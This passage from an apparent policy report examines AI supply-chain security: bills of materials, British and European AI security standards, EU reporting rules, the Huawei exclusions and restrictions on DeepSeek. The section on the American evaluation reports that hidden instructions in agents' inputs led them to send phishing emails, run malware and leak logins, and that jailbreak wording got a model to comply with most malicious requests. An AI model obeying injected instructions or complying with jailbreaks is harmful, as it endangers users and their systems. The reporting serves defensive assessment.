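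The tools also depend on what publishers write about their own models. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), researchers generated lists for models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing website. Their tool, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), collects a model's description, licence and settings from its public page. The researchers then checked that each list had the right structure. If a publisher names the wrong parent model on the model's page, the tool can copy the mistake into a correctly structured list.

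An organisation can scan a finished piece of ordinary software for components that its SBOM leaves out. There is no equally dependable way to tell from a model's weights which datasets it was trained on. An auditor with access to the developer's training records could check the list against them, but the G7 agencies did not propose audits.

### Formats and readers

The two dominant file formats are SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, backed by OWASP and the standards body Ecma International. Both can now describe models and datasets. The G7 agencies do not choose between them, and CISA and its partners advise organisations to accept any widely used format that works with other formats.

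The rivalry is probably a minor nuisance, because software can convert a hash or a version number from one format to the other. But conversion does not help when two vendors mean different things by the same field. For example, there is no universal scheme for describing how sensitive a dataset is. Friedman and Leiserson see the main gap between governments' broad goals and the file formats, where nobody has settled exactly what information organisations should keep and exchange. National projects could widen that gap. India's cyber agency has its own guidelines on several kinds of bill of materials, and a British trade association is working on another design for AI.

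Even a good list is useful only if someone checks it, and a ministry with a thousand software products cannot read a thousand lists each time a vendor updates something. The G7 working group concedes that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. For ordinary software, a vendor can already publish an advisory in a format that a customer's tools match against the customer's SBOMs. To do the same for a poisoned model, the agency that issues the warning has to use an identifier that also appears in the lists. Otherwise, people have to search the lists by comparing names.

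Companies that sell tools for making these lists were among the first to comment, and they were mostly pleased. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats told CyberScoop that the G7 text covered 80 to 90% of what was needed and gave the field a clear baseline. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber also welcomed it, but was concerned about how easily organisations could put it into practice. Both men have built tools that generate such lists, so they have experience with them and a commercial interest in them.

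Raidman mainly criticised the text for not dealing adequately with AI systems while they are running. An AI agent may fetch a document or call an outside tool that its vendor did not know about when it wrote the list. Friedman and Leiserson accept this limit. They see the list as a record of what a system is built from, and leave its behaviour at a given moment to other methods, such as monitoring.

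### Creating supply and demand

Better lists need vendors that can produce them and customers that insist on having them. Friedman and Leiserson propose a route for each.

On the supply side, they want a neutral non-profit to bring together AI developers, cloud companies, security specialists, officials and customers to agree on a shorter set of fields. The group would choose information that suppliers can easily obtain, that helps with security, and that different organisations would record the same way. A model's hash and supplier meet these criteria fairly well, but a dataset's country of origin meets them poorly because many datasets combine material from all over the world. The two men still include it among 21 fields that a government should consider, since some buyers will care about it.

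They think that an open process would produce a more practical list than the G7's, which they criticise for lacking community input. Friedman ran the US government's open process for ordinary SBOMs, so he is defending a method he helped to create. That process produced a baseline that tool makers and regulators in several countries went on to use. But an open process for AI would be slow. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to finish the list and another 180 to start requiring it in contracts, almost two years in total, and AI developers will have replaced their models several times by then.

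Governments could start on the demand side at once by requiring suppliers in their contracts to know what is in their AI products, keep an inventory, and be able to assess quickly whether a new threat affects those products. Suppliers could keep the inventory in any form and would not have to hand it over. There are precedents for this. The payment card industry requires companies to keep an inventory of outside software in their own programs, and Congress has required federal contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

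In the hypothetical search, such a contract would have been the quickest way to deal with the 57 remote systems. It would have helped less with the 31 descendants, which the allies found by searching lists they already held. A customer also has to rely on the supplier's word if the supplier keeps the records to itself. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that laws against false claims to the government can deter dishonest answers, provided the contract is clear enough about what the supplier promised.

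They recommend doing both, because each route could correct the other's weakness. Experts may never agree on the fields if no customer is waiting for the result. If customers make demands before the experts agree, vendors will have to prepare a different list for each customer and will probably lobby against the whole idea. Deadlines that tighten in stages would give the experts a reason to finish and the vendors time to adapt.

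Much depends on whether governments will use their buying power, and the American record is mixed. In January 2026, four months before CISA published the G7 text, the White House budget office withdrew its rule that software suppliers must attest to their security practices, and left federal agencies to decide what to ask for based on risk. US law is stricter on medical devices. A manufacturer that wants approval for a device with cyber risks must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM, and the regulator may refuse to consider the application if the SBOM is deficient, as Morgan Lewis notes. Manufacturers comply because they cannot sell the device otherwise. The G7 governments could apply some of the same pressure by asking for this information in their own contracts, and providers would find it harder to refuse all seven than a single ministry.

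### What a hardware list would add

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the chips, circuit boards and other physical parts of a machine, and can include who made them and where. The G7 text has one field for an HBOM, which holds a link to it if one exists.

An HBOM would help with problems that the other clusters barely cover. If researchers found a flaw in the firmware of a particular AI chip, or police found a batch of counterfeit memory, an operator could look up which machines contained those parts. An ally that had decided to exclude a manufacturer could check how much of that manufacturer's equipment it still used. An HBOM would not have found the hidden trigger in the invented search, because the fault was in the model's weights. The providers of the 57 remote systems would have to keep the hardware lists as well, since they own the machines.

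HBOMs are much less developed than SBOMs. Sara Friedman (2025) reported in *Former CISA SBOM official previews new Hardware Bill of Materials effort* that Allan Friedman began planning an open process for them after he left CISA. He told her that people in government assumed HBOMs must exist because SBOMs did. In *Building an Interoperable HBOM Ecosystem for Energy Sector Supply Chain Security*, he and Leiserson have since argued for HBOMs in electricity supply, where a compromised component could threaten the grid.

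Physical parts are also harder to check than files, because nobody can hash a chip the way a buyer can hash a model. An HBOM can record part and serial numbers, but a counterfeiter can print the same numbers on a fake, so the operator still has to inspect the part or trust its supplier.

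## From a British code to a European standard

Like the G7's ingredients list, Britain's advice on AI security began as voluntary, but Britain wrote it in the language of a technical standard and planned from the start to give it to a standards body. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. Just over ten months later, a European standards body adopted nearly the same text as a European Standard, EN 304 223. Suppliers in many countries can now work from one set of requirements, but following them does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act, which has its own cybersecurity rules.

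### What the code asks for

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted on the plan from May to August 2024. Of the respondents, 80% endorsed it, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

The code has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal, and 72 numbered provisions. Forty-nine of the provisions contain at least one requirement ("shall"), and the other 23 contain only recommendations ("should").

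Most of the principles list the groups mainly responsible for them. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators put it to use, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One company can fill all three roles.

The code's supply-chain principle lets an operator use a model with poor documentation or security if the operator records the reason (such as the lack of another supplier), assesses the risk, puts other safeguards in place and shares the explanation with users. Developers and operators must also repeat evaluations of any released model they intend to use, rather than rely on the publisher's results. Elsewhere the code lets operators weigh the cost of a safeguard against their own tolerance for risk, so two companies could follow it and end up with very different levels of protection.

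### Who drafted it and who approved it

Britain kept its place in European standard-setting after it left the EU because the standards bodies are not EU institutions. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has more than 900 member organisations from 62 countries, including companies, universities and government bodies. The UK government (2025) announced that it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a new standard and later update its own text to match.

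ETSI's committee on securing AI drafted the technical specification, TS 104 223, and published it in April 2025, less than three months after the British code. The specification has the same 13 principles and 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025).

A specification needs only the committee's approval, but a European Standard must also go to the national standards bodies. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), ETSI gathered comments through the bodies of more than 30 European countries. The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted the standard. The national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Canada, Japan and the United States had no national vote at this stage, although companies from anywhere can join ETSI.

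The requirements hardly changed between the British code and the European standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the final standard, still has 72 provisions, and most match the British wording. The main addition is a set of notes that relate the code's roles to those in the AI Act. A developer, or an operator that changes a system it bought, can be a provider under the Act, and providers bear most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The standard also counts companies that only maintain a system as operators. It leaves out a British table under which firms that sell models without developing or deploying them were probably out of scope.

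ETSI attributes the agreement to early consultation. It says hundreds of organisations, and government departments from more than 20 countries, had commented on the British documents. The text's general wording must have helped too, because a national body has little reason to oppose a requirement for "proportionate protections" when each company decides what is proportionate.

### Why EU law asks for something else

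Only some European Standards are harmonised standards, which a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the body has adopted the standard, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A supplier that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. Suppliers may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their product meets those requirements.

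EN 304 223 did not begin with such a request. For the AI Act, the Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC, the two other recognised European standards bodies. In the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI has mapped its standard to the AI Act and describes it as positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions. The mapping can help a supplier find measures likely to be relevant, but it creates no presumption of conformity.

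The legal requirement itself is Article 15. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes software for ranking job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain machines. Providers have to give such systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Under the fifth paragraph, the systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. That paragraph lists five dangers:

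- poisoned training data
- poisoned pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make a model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The Act doesn't specify how resistant a system must be.

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing a standard to address that. The May 2026 draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), sets out measures for each of the five dangers and has a chapter on testing, with sections on resistance to poisoning and acceptance criteria. EN 304 223 also requires security testing but gives no criteria for passing. The CEN-CENELEC draft is somewhat flexible too. A provider that cannot reasonably use a technique may substitute another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

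The two texts also differ in scope. The CEN and CENELEC draft for the AI Act leaves ordinary security, such as protecting servers and networks, to other standards. ETSI's EN 304 223 includes access controls, staff training, incident plans and secure disposal. A company that followed only the draft would still need much of EN 304 223, or something like it.

### The timetable in December 2026

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. On 24 July, days before that deadline, the EU published an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the law was partly meant to ensure companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements start.

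| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | The draft cybersecurity standard goes to national bodies for comment |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management |
| 12 January 2027 | Forecast publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI built into regulated products |

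The October announcement, reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, concerned EN 18286. That standard shows the procedure can produce a result, but it gives no presumption of conformity with cybersecurity requirements. The January date is only a forecast, taken from the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft. Even if the committee meets it, the Commission still has to publish the reference, and suppliers of stand-alone systems will have less than eleven months to adjust.

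The British standards body is a member of CEN, so it could comment on the draft and must adopt the finished standard unchanged. Other people find it harder to follow the work. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German catalogue entry, lists the draft at prices from €149.80, whereas anyone can download ETSI's standard for free. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her concern is reasonable, because in practice these committees decide much of what "appropriate" cybersecurity means.

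### The American route

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15. NIST is instead adapting two documents that many organisations already use.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes such as knowing what equipment and data an organisation has. Federal agencies have had to use it since a 2017 executive order. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the framework to AI, and took comments until 30 January 2026 (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025). The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI by attackers, and the use of AI in cyber defence. Only the first of these overlaps much with the British code.

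NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026 but has not finished it. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* project page listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the new name stands for "Super Intelligence", which NIST now uses on the page in place of "artificial intelligence". The profile's subject has not changed, though foreign readers could think it is about some future technology.

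The other document is NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of hundreds of security controls from which federal agencies choose for their systems. An overlay is a selection of those controls, adapted to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including generative models, predictive models and AI agents. NIST calls the project COSAiS and does not appear to have completed any of the overlays. They could affect suppliers more directly than the profile, because an agency can write individual controls into a contract.

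ETSI has already mapped its standard to NIST's profile. That mapping may need revision when the profile is final.

### Where the training data came from

Suppose a British company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its customers are an employer in Manchester, another in Hamburg, and an American federal agency. The company trained its model on two million job advertisements from public websites and 300,000 CVs licensed from a recruitment firm.

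For the Manchester customer, the company follows EN 304 223, which requires it to document how it obtained the public advertisements, where they came from and how the model uses them. It should also record each page's address and download time, so that it can trace poisoning discovered after training. If an attacker bought an expired domain on 3 March and replaced its pages, the company can check whether it downloaded them before or after that date. The download time does not prove what a page contained, however, and the provision does not call for a hash of the data. The documentation requirement covers only public data, so documenting the source of the licensed CVs is a recommendation.

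The Hamburg sale brings the software under the AI Act, which classes recruitment as a high-risk use. The relevant rules are in Article 10 and the Act's list of technical documentation, rather than Article 15, and they cover all the training data, including the CVs. The company will have to describe where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. For personal data, it must also know why the data were originally collected. These rules address poor or biased data at least as much as sabotage. The download log would provide little of the information needed about the CVs, since it doesn't record what the applicants thought they were agreeing to.

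In the United States, whether data provenance is tracked depends largely on the agency. The Cybersecurity Framework includes keeping an inventory of important data and information about them, and NIST gives tracking their provenance as one example of how to do this. The control catalogue covers provenance more directly in SR-4, under which organisations document, monitor and maintain the provenance of chosen systems, components and associated data. But SR-4 is not in the catalogue's standard baselines, so an agency has to add it deliberately. An AI overlay could make adding it the normal choice.

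| | EN 304 223 | EU AI Act | NIST documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data | Mainly public data | All training data for a high-risk system | Data the organisation or agency selects |
| Main purpose | Tracing poisoned data | Data quality, bias and accountability | Managing security risk |
| Is it binding? | Only through a contract or other rule | Yes, from December 2027 for this product | For an agency, once it selects the control |
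| Who examines the record | The customer, if it asks | The provider, and regulators on request | The agency |

The company could use much of the same evidence in Manchester, Hamburg and Washington, including its inventory, download log, threat analysis and records of changes to the model. It would make sense to keep the log for the CVs as well as the advertisements, and to add hashes, even though ETSI does not require either.

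For Hamburg, the company would also have to examine its data for bias, test the system against whatever criteria the harmonised standard sets, and sign a declaration that the software meets EU law. The Act lets providers of recruitment software assess themselves, so the company would not need an outside laboratory, but it would still be legally responsible if its assessment was wrong. The American agency would decide for itself whether to authorise the system, and could ask for controls that neither European text mentions. None of these requirements depends on who owns the supplier, though the EU has proposed separate rules on high-risk suppliers.

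A common test would reduce the repetition. ETSI's standard refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity with its provisions. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, describes that document as still in development. A certificate based on it could satisfy the Manchester employer and help persuade the others, but EU and US authorities would not have to accept it.

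### A legal duty to report exploited flaws

The rules described so far cover what a supplier does before an attack. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires suppliers to report attacks. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with earlier practice, in which companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily. The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and the EU's online reporting platform [opened the same day].

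cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an independent guide to the law, confirms both.

Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Severe incidents include an intruder planting malicious code in a software update. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the duty also applies to organisations that support open-source projects, to the extent that they help develop the products.

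| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The early warning can be very short. The 72-hour notification describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps that users can take. Only the final report has to include the severity of the flaw, details of the fix and, if the manufacturer has it, information about the attacker. A manufacturer that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

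How far this covers AI depends on how the supplier delivers it. If someone exploits a backdoor in a camera's AI model, the manufacturer would probably have to report it. The Act does not generally cover a stand-alone service that runs on the provider's own computers. Many of the most capable models are available only as such services, so attacks on them may never enter the reporting system.

### Who sees the reports

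A manufacturer files each report once, and it goes at the same time to ENISA and to the national incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). A company with no EU establishment reports through the country of its representative, importer or distributor. The receiving team then passes the report to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is on sale.

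Governments outside the EU have no right to see these reports. An American company may have to tell ENISA about an attack on its product without having to tell CISA, so European officials could know first. Britain is also outside the reporting system, although it supplied the text of the European AI security standard. A national team may choose to warn a foreign counterpart, since EU law allows such cooperation and encourages the use of the Traffic Light Protocol. Otherwise, allies may have to wait until a flaw is public and ENISA enters it in the European vulnerability database, which is separate from the American-funded CVE list.

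In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the plan, dozens of security specialists objected to it in an open letter. They warned that governments would be collecting information about unfixed flaws. Criminals or foreign spies might steal this information, and governments might use the flaws for surveillance. The specialists also feared that researchers would become less willing to report flaws to manufacturers.

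The final law partly addresses this concern. The first two reports need not explain how to carry out the attack, and at least one attacker already knows about any flaw in the collection. A national team can also delay passing a report to other teams in exceptional cases, under conditions that the European Commission set out in December 2025. But a thief would still learn from even a vague report which product has an exploitable flaw and roughly where to look. Delaying a report helps keep the flaw secret, but it also withholds the warning from defenders in other countries, who may already be under attack. The platform is only three months old, so there is little evidence yet on which risk is greater.

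The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 and sets security requirements for the products themselves. This avoids some duplication, because a high-risk AI product that meets those requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if its declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the necessary level. The standards supporting the Act are also late, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

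### What mutual recognition would take

There is no known mutual recognition agreement that specifically covers AI security. The AI Act makes one possible, since it allows assessment bodies from outside the EU to carry out official assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU. For now, a supplier can show its test results to a foreign buyer, but the buyer's government does not have to accept them.

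Security labels for connected devices show how governments could make more progress. In 2018 Britain published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The standards body ETSI turned it into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Singapore drew on that standard for a labelling scheme with four levels. At the first two, the manufacturer declares that its product complies. At the third, an approved laboratory analyses the software, and at the fourth it also tries to break into the device.

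Finland agreed to recognise Singapore's labels in 2021, Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. Singapore treats a Finnish label as equal to its third level, but a German one as equal only to its second, because the German label rests on the manufacturer's declaration. A German manufacturer that wants a higher label in Singapore still needs a laboratory test. The governments could keep different schemes as long as they agreed on what each label proved.

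EN 304 223 could serve as a similar common text for AI, and ETSI has already mapped it to Singapore's guidelines on AI security. Governments would still need an agreed test, laboratories they trust to perform it, and a rule on how much a developer may change a model before its label expires.

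## Excluding a supplier: Huawei's equipment and DeepSeek's models

A security label for a camera or speaker depends on the product and how it was tested, not on the manufacturer's country. With some suppliers, governments also want to know who could give the manufacturer orders, and two Chinese companies have forced allies to decide how much that matters. Huawei makes equipment for telephone networks, and the dispute was about its place in 5G, the fifth generation of mobile technology. In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tests and that anyone could download for free.

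Governments can judge such a supplier by testing its products for flaws and hidden functions, or by considering which state could compel it to cooperate. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and Western officials fear that Beijing could use it to make a company copy data or plant a backdoor. Huawei has said that it would refuse, but product tests cannot show whether it would or could do so.

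### Testing Huawei in Britain

Britain relied mainly on testing. In 2010 Huawei opened and funded an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances examined Huawei's source code. From 2014 a board led by a senior British cyber official supervised the work and reported on it every year.

In its 2019 report, the board gave only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and it blamed poor engineering. One product's software contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in the others. The centre also had trouble confirming that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same result twice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not believe the defects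 came from interference by the Chinese state.

The tests found many flaws, and every finding was useful to network operators, since any skilled attacker can exploit a flaw left by carelessness. But even a perfect result would have covered only the versions tested. A network supplier sends updates for years, and each one could add something harmful.

### Judging the supplier's government

Officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague in May 2019 to discuss 5G security. Washington was lobbying its allies to ban Huawei, according to a news report from the meeting, *30 nations pitch internet security rules amid Huawei concern* (2019). The Czech chairman of the Prague 5G Security Conference issued a non-binding statement, *The Prague Proposals* (2019). It advised governments to consider "the overall risk of influence on a supplier by a third country", as quoted by SecurityWeek, including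 that country's model of governance and whether it had security agreements with the buyer. It also advised them to consider the rule of law, alongside technical standards, when assessing vendors. The White House endorsed the text.

The EU included similar criteria in its 5G toolbox in January 2020. The toolbox gave member states a common method for assessing risk and a list of measures, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers in the most sensitive parts of a network. It contained no blanket ban, and each government still made the final decision about its suppliers, as ITPro's *EU to allow "high risk" 5G suppliers, including Huawei* explained at the time.

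Many more EU governments took the power to exclude suppliers than used it. By the second progress report, in 2023, 21 of the 27 EU members had passed laws that let them restrict high-risk suppliers and three more were preparing them, according to the 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*. Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) lists only Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary as EU members without a framework in March 2026, with one proposed in Croatia. But only eleven members had imposed restrictions by August 2024, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (Kroet 2024). These counts are rough because some governments keep their decisions confidential, as the European Commission noted in its 2023 review of the toolbox.

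That review named Huawei and the smaller Chinese manufacturer ZTE. The Commission considered them more likely than other suppliers to come under a foreign government's influence, and said national decisions to exclude them were justified. It could not order the remaining member states to exclude them. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, lists Belgium, Denmark, Portugal, Romania, Sweden and the Baltic states among those that excluded suppliers and then faced lawsuits, Chinese retaliation or both. Germany acted later and more gently, agreeing with its operators in 2024 that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace certain management software elsewhere in the networks by the end of 2029.

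### American warnings and the British reversal

The United States wanted its allies to decide faster and warned that their choices could affect intelligence sharing. In March 2019 its ambassador in Berlin, Richard Grenell, wrote to the German economy minister that the United States could not maintain the same level of cooperation with German security agencies if Huawei or other Chinese vendors helped build Germany's 5G network. Two months later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in London that inadequate security would impede America's ability to share certain information within trusted networks.

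The technical argument behind the threat is weaker than it sounds. An ally's officials might discuss American intelligence over a network that uses Huawei's equipment, but governments send their most secret material over separate encrypted systems, which don't rely on the public network to keep messages private. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in January 2020 that he had no reason to think the relationship with America would suffer. Later that month Britain let Huawei stay in the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, with its share capped at 35%.

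The decision lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July ministers told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers expected these measures and the January restrictions together to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

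Britain's official reason for changing its mind was a chip rule. The government was also facing a revolt among its own members of parliament, so the NCSC's advice may have given it a convenient reason to reverse its decision. Either way, the testing arrangement had depended on a supply chain that a third country could disrupt. Washington is not publicly known to have stopped sharing intelligence with Britain or Germany over Huawei, although outsiders would struggle to detect a quiet reduction on a few subjects. The threat alone can't explain the outcome, since Britain had initially approved Huawei's equipment despite hearing it repeatedly.

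### The EU's attempt at a binding rule

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace national discretion with EU law. The mechanism in the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) has several steps:

1. The Commission, or at least three member states, asks for a joint risk assessment of a supply chain, which should take no more than six months.
2. If a foreign country appears to pose "serious and structural non-technical risks", the Commission investigates and can designate it.
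3. The Commission identifies the key assets in a sector and decides what operators must do to protect them, which can include a ban on certain suppliers' parts.
4. After checking who owns and controls the companies concerned, it publishes a list of high-risk suppliers. A supplier from a designated country can apply for an exemption.

The rules would cover 18 sectors, from energy and banking to food and research, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. They are not limited to particular technologies, so an AI component in a hospital or power company could in principle fall under them. Designating a country would also shut its suppliers out of EU funding, public procurement and standard-setting, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Assessors could not certify a high-risk supplier's 5G products under the EU scheme,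 the Commission says, so a supplier could not leave the high-risk category by passing tests.

Mobile operators would face the strictest deadline, with at most 36 months to remove the listed suppliers from key parts of their networks. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, that period starts when the law enters into force. The law firm CMS says it starts when the supplier list is published, which could be considerably later.

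Several governments doubted that the EU had this much power over national security and asked the lawyers of the Council, where governments negotiate EU law, to check. A case from Estonia, where authorities had refused to let the operator Elisa use Huawei equipment, gave them some support. In March 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, set out how such disputes should be decided. Under the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), a state may exclude equipment because of who made it, but may not act on "a general suspicion". It has to assess how the operator would use the equipment and what could go wrong, and a court must be able to review whether the measure is proportionate. The opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow it, governments will need technical evidence even for a decision based on the supplier's nationality.

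By the end of November the member states had dropped the power to designate countries, according to a Politico report cited in Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The governments feared commercial retaliation from Beijing. They would still let regulators ban an individual company's equipment, so Huawei's could still be banned. In the Commission's draft, a supplier was high-risk because of its link to a designated country. Without that link, regulators will need a new legal test for choosing companies, but Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026) quotes none. Regulators would have to justify each listing on its own facts, which is slower but closer to what Ćapeta recommended.

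None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has an equal say, and at least one member, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands, objects to the Council's retreat. For now, the closest thing to a common EU approach outside 5G is another voluntary toolbox, which the European Commission announced in *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* (2026). It includes advice on using several vendors and reducing dependence on high-risk ones.

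### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks, mostly without waiting for one another. These were among the first measures:

| Government | Date in 2025 | Main ground | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January | Privacy | Processing of data from users in Italy |
| Taiwan | January | National security | Public agencies and critical infrastructure |
| Australia | February | Security of government systems | Federal government systems and devices |
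| South Korea | February | Privacy | New downloads of the app, until April |
| Germany | June | Privacy | A Berlin regulator's request that Apple and Google remove the app |
| Czechia | July | National security | Public administration |

In the United States, the Navy, NASA and the state of Texas were among the first to ban their staff from using DeepSeek, but no early federal order covered the whole government or the public.

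The legal basis for each measure largely determined how far it reached. A privacy regulator can act for every consumer in the country, but only over personal data. Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored the data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The Berlin regulator objected that DeepSeek sent users' data to China without showing that the data would have protection equivalent to the EU's.

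South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data abroad without their consent, and downloads resumed after the company revised its privacy policy. A supplier can't resolve a security objection to its home country's laws by revising its own policies. However, governments that cited security mostly restricted DeepSeek only on their own devices, where they need no more legal authority than any employer. Australians, for example, could still use DeepSeek on their own phones.

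Nearly all these measures concerned the app, the website or the company's online service. The Czech cyber agency was unusually explicit about this, exempting from its warning open DeepSeek models that an organisation runs on its own machines without any contact with the company's servers.

### The American evaluation

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published test results for three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with three closed American models and one open American model, gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's publicly downloadable weights on its own servers, so the results don't cover how DeepSeek's app handles data.

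The largest differences were in security. In one set of tests, CAISI gave AI agents an ordinary task and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

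CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model matched DeepSeek's performance at 35% lower cost on average across 13 benchmarks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

These numbers are useful to a buyer, but they don't show sabotage. A model that obeys hidden instructions is dangerous whoever made it, as were Huawei's 70 copies of OpenSSL. CAISI tested no European, Japanese or Korean models, so an ally cannot tell from the study how its own suppliers would compare. CAISI is also not a neutral laboratory, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted",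 a warning that would also cover French and Korean models. However, another government can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which nobody can do with a secret intelligence assessment.

The figures also go out of date quickly. CAISI later examined Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The agency rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. A supplier's country therefore does not predict a model's behaviour very precisely, even on a political matter like censorship.

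In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases under ordinary conditions, and in about 27% when the researchers mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. They suggested that the increase might be an unintended effect of training the model to respect Chinese political rules. An evaluator who didn't mention Tibet would have missed the increase.

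### What open weights change

The strongest argument for judging Huawei's equipment by its maker was that Huawei stays connected to it, but DeepSeek cannot update a downloaded copy of R1, switch it off or see what users type into it. Microsoft put R1 on its own cloud service within days of the release, and customers who use it there send their data to an American company. For them, Chinese law matters only for what DeepSeek might have put into the weights before releasing them.

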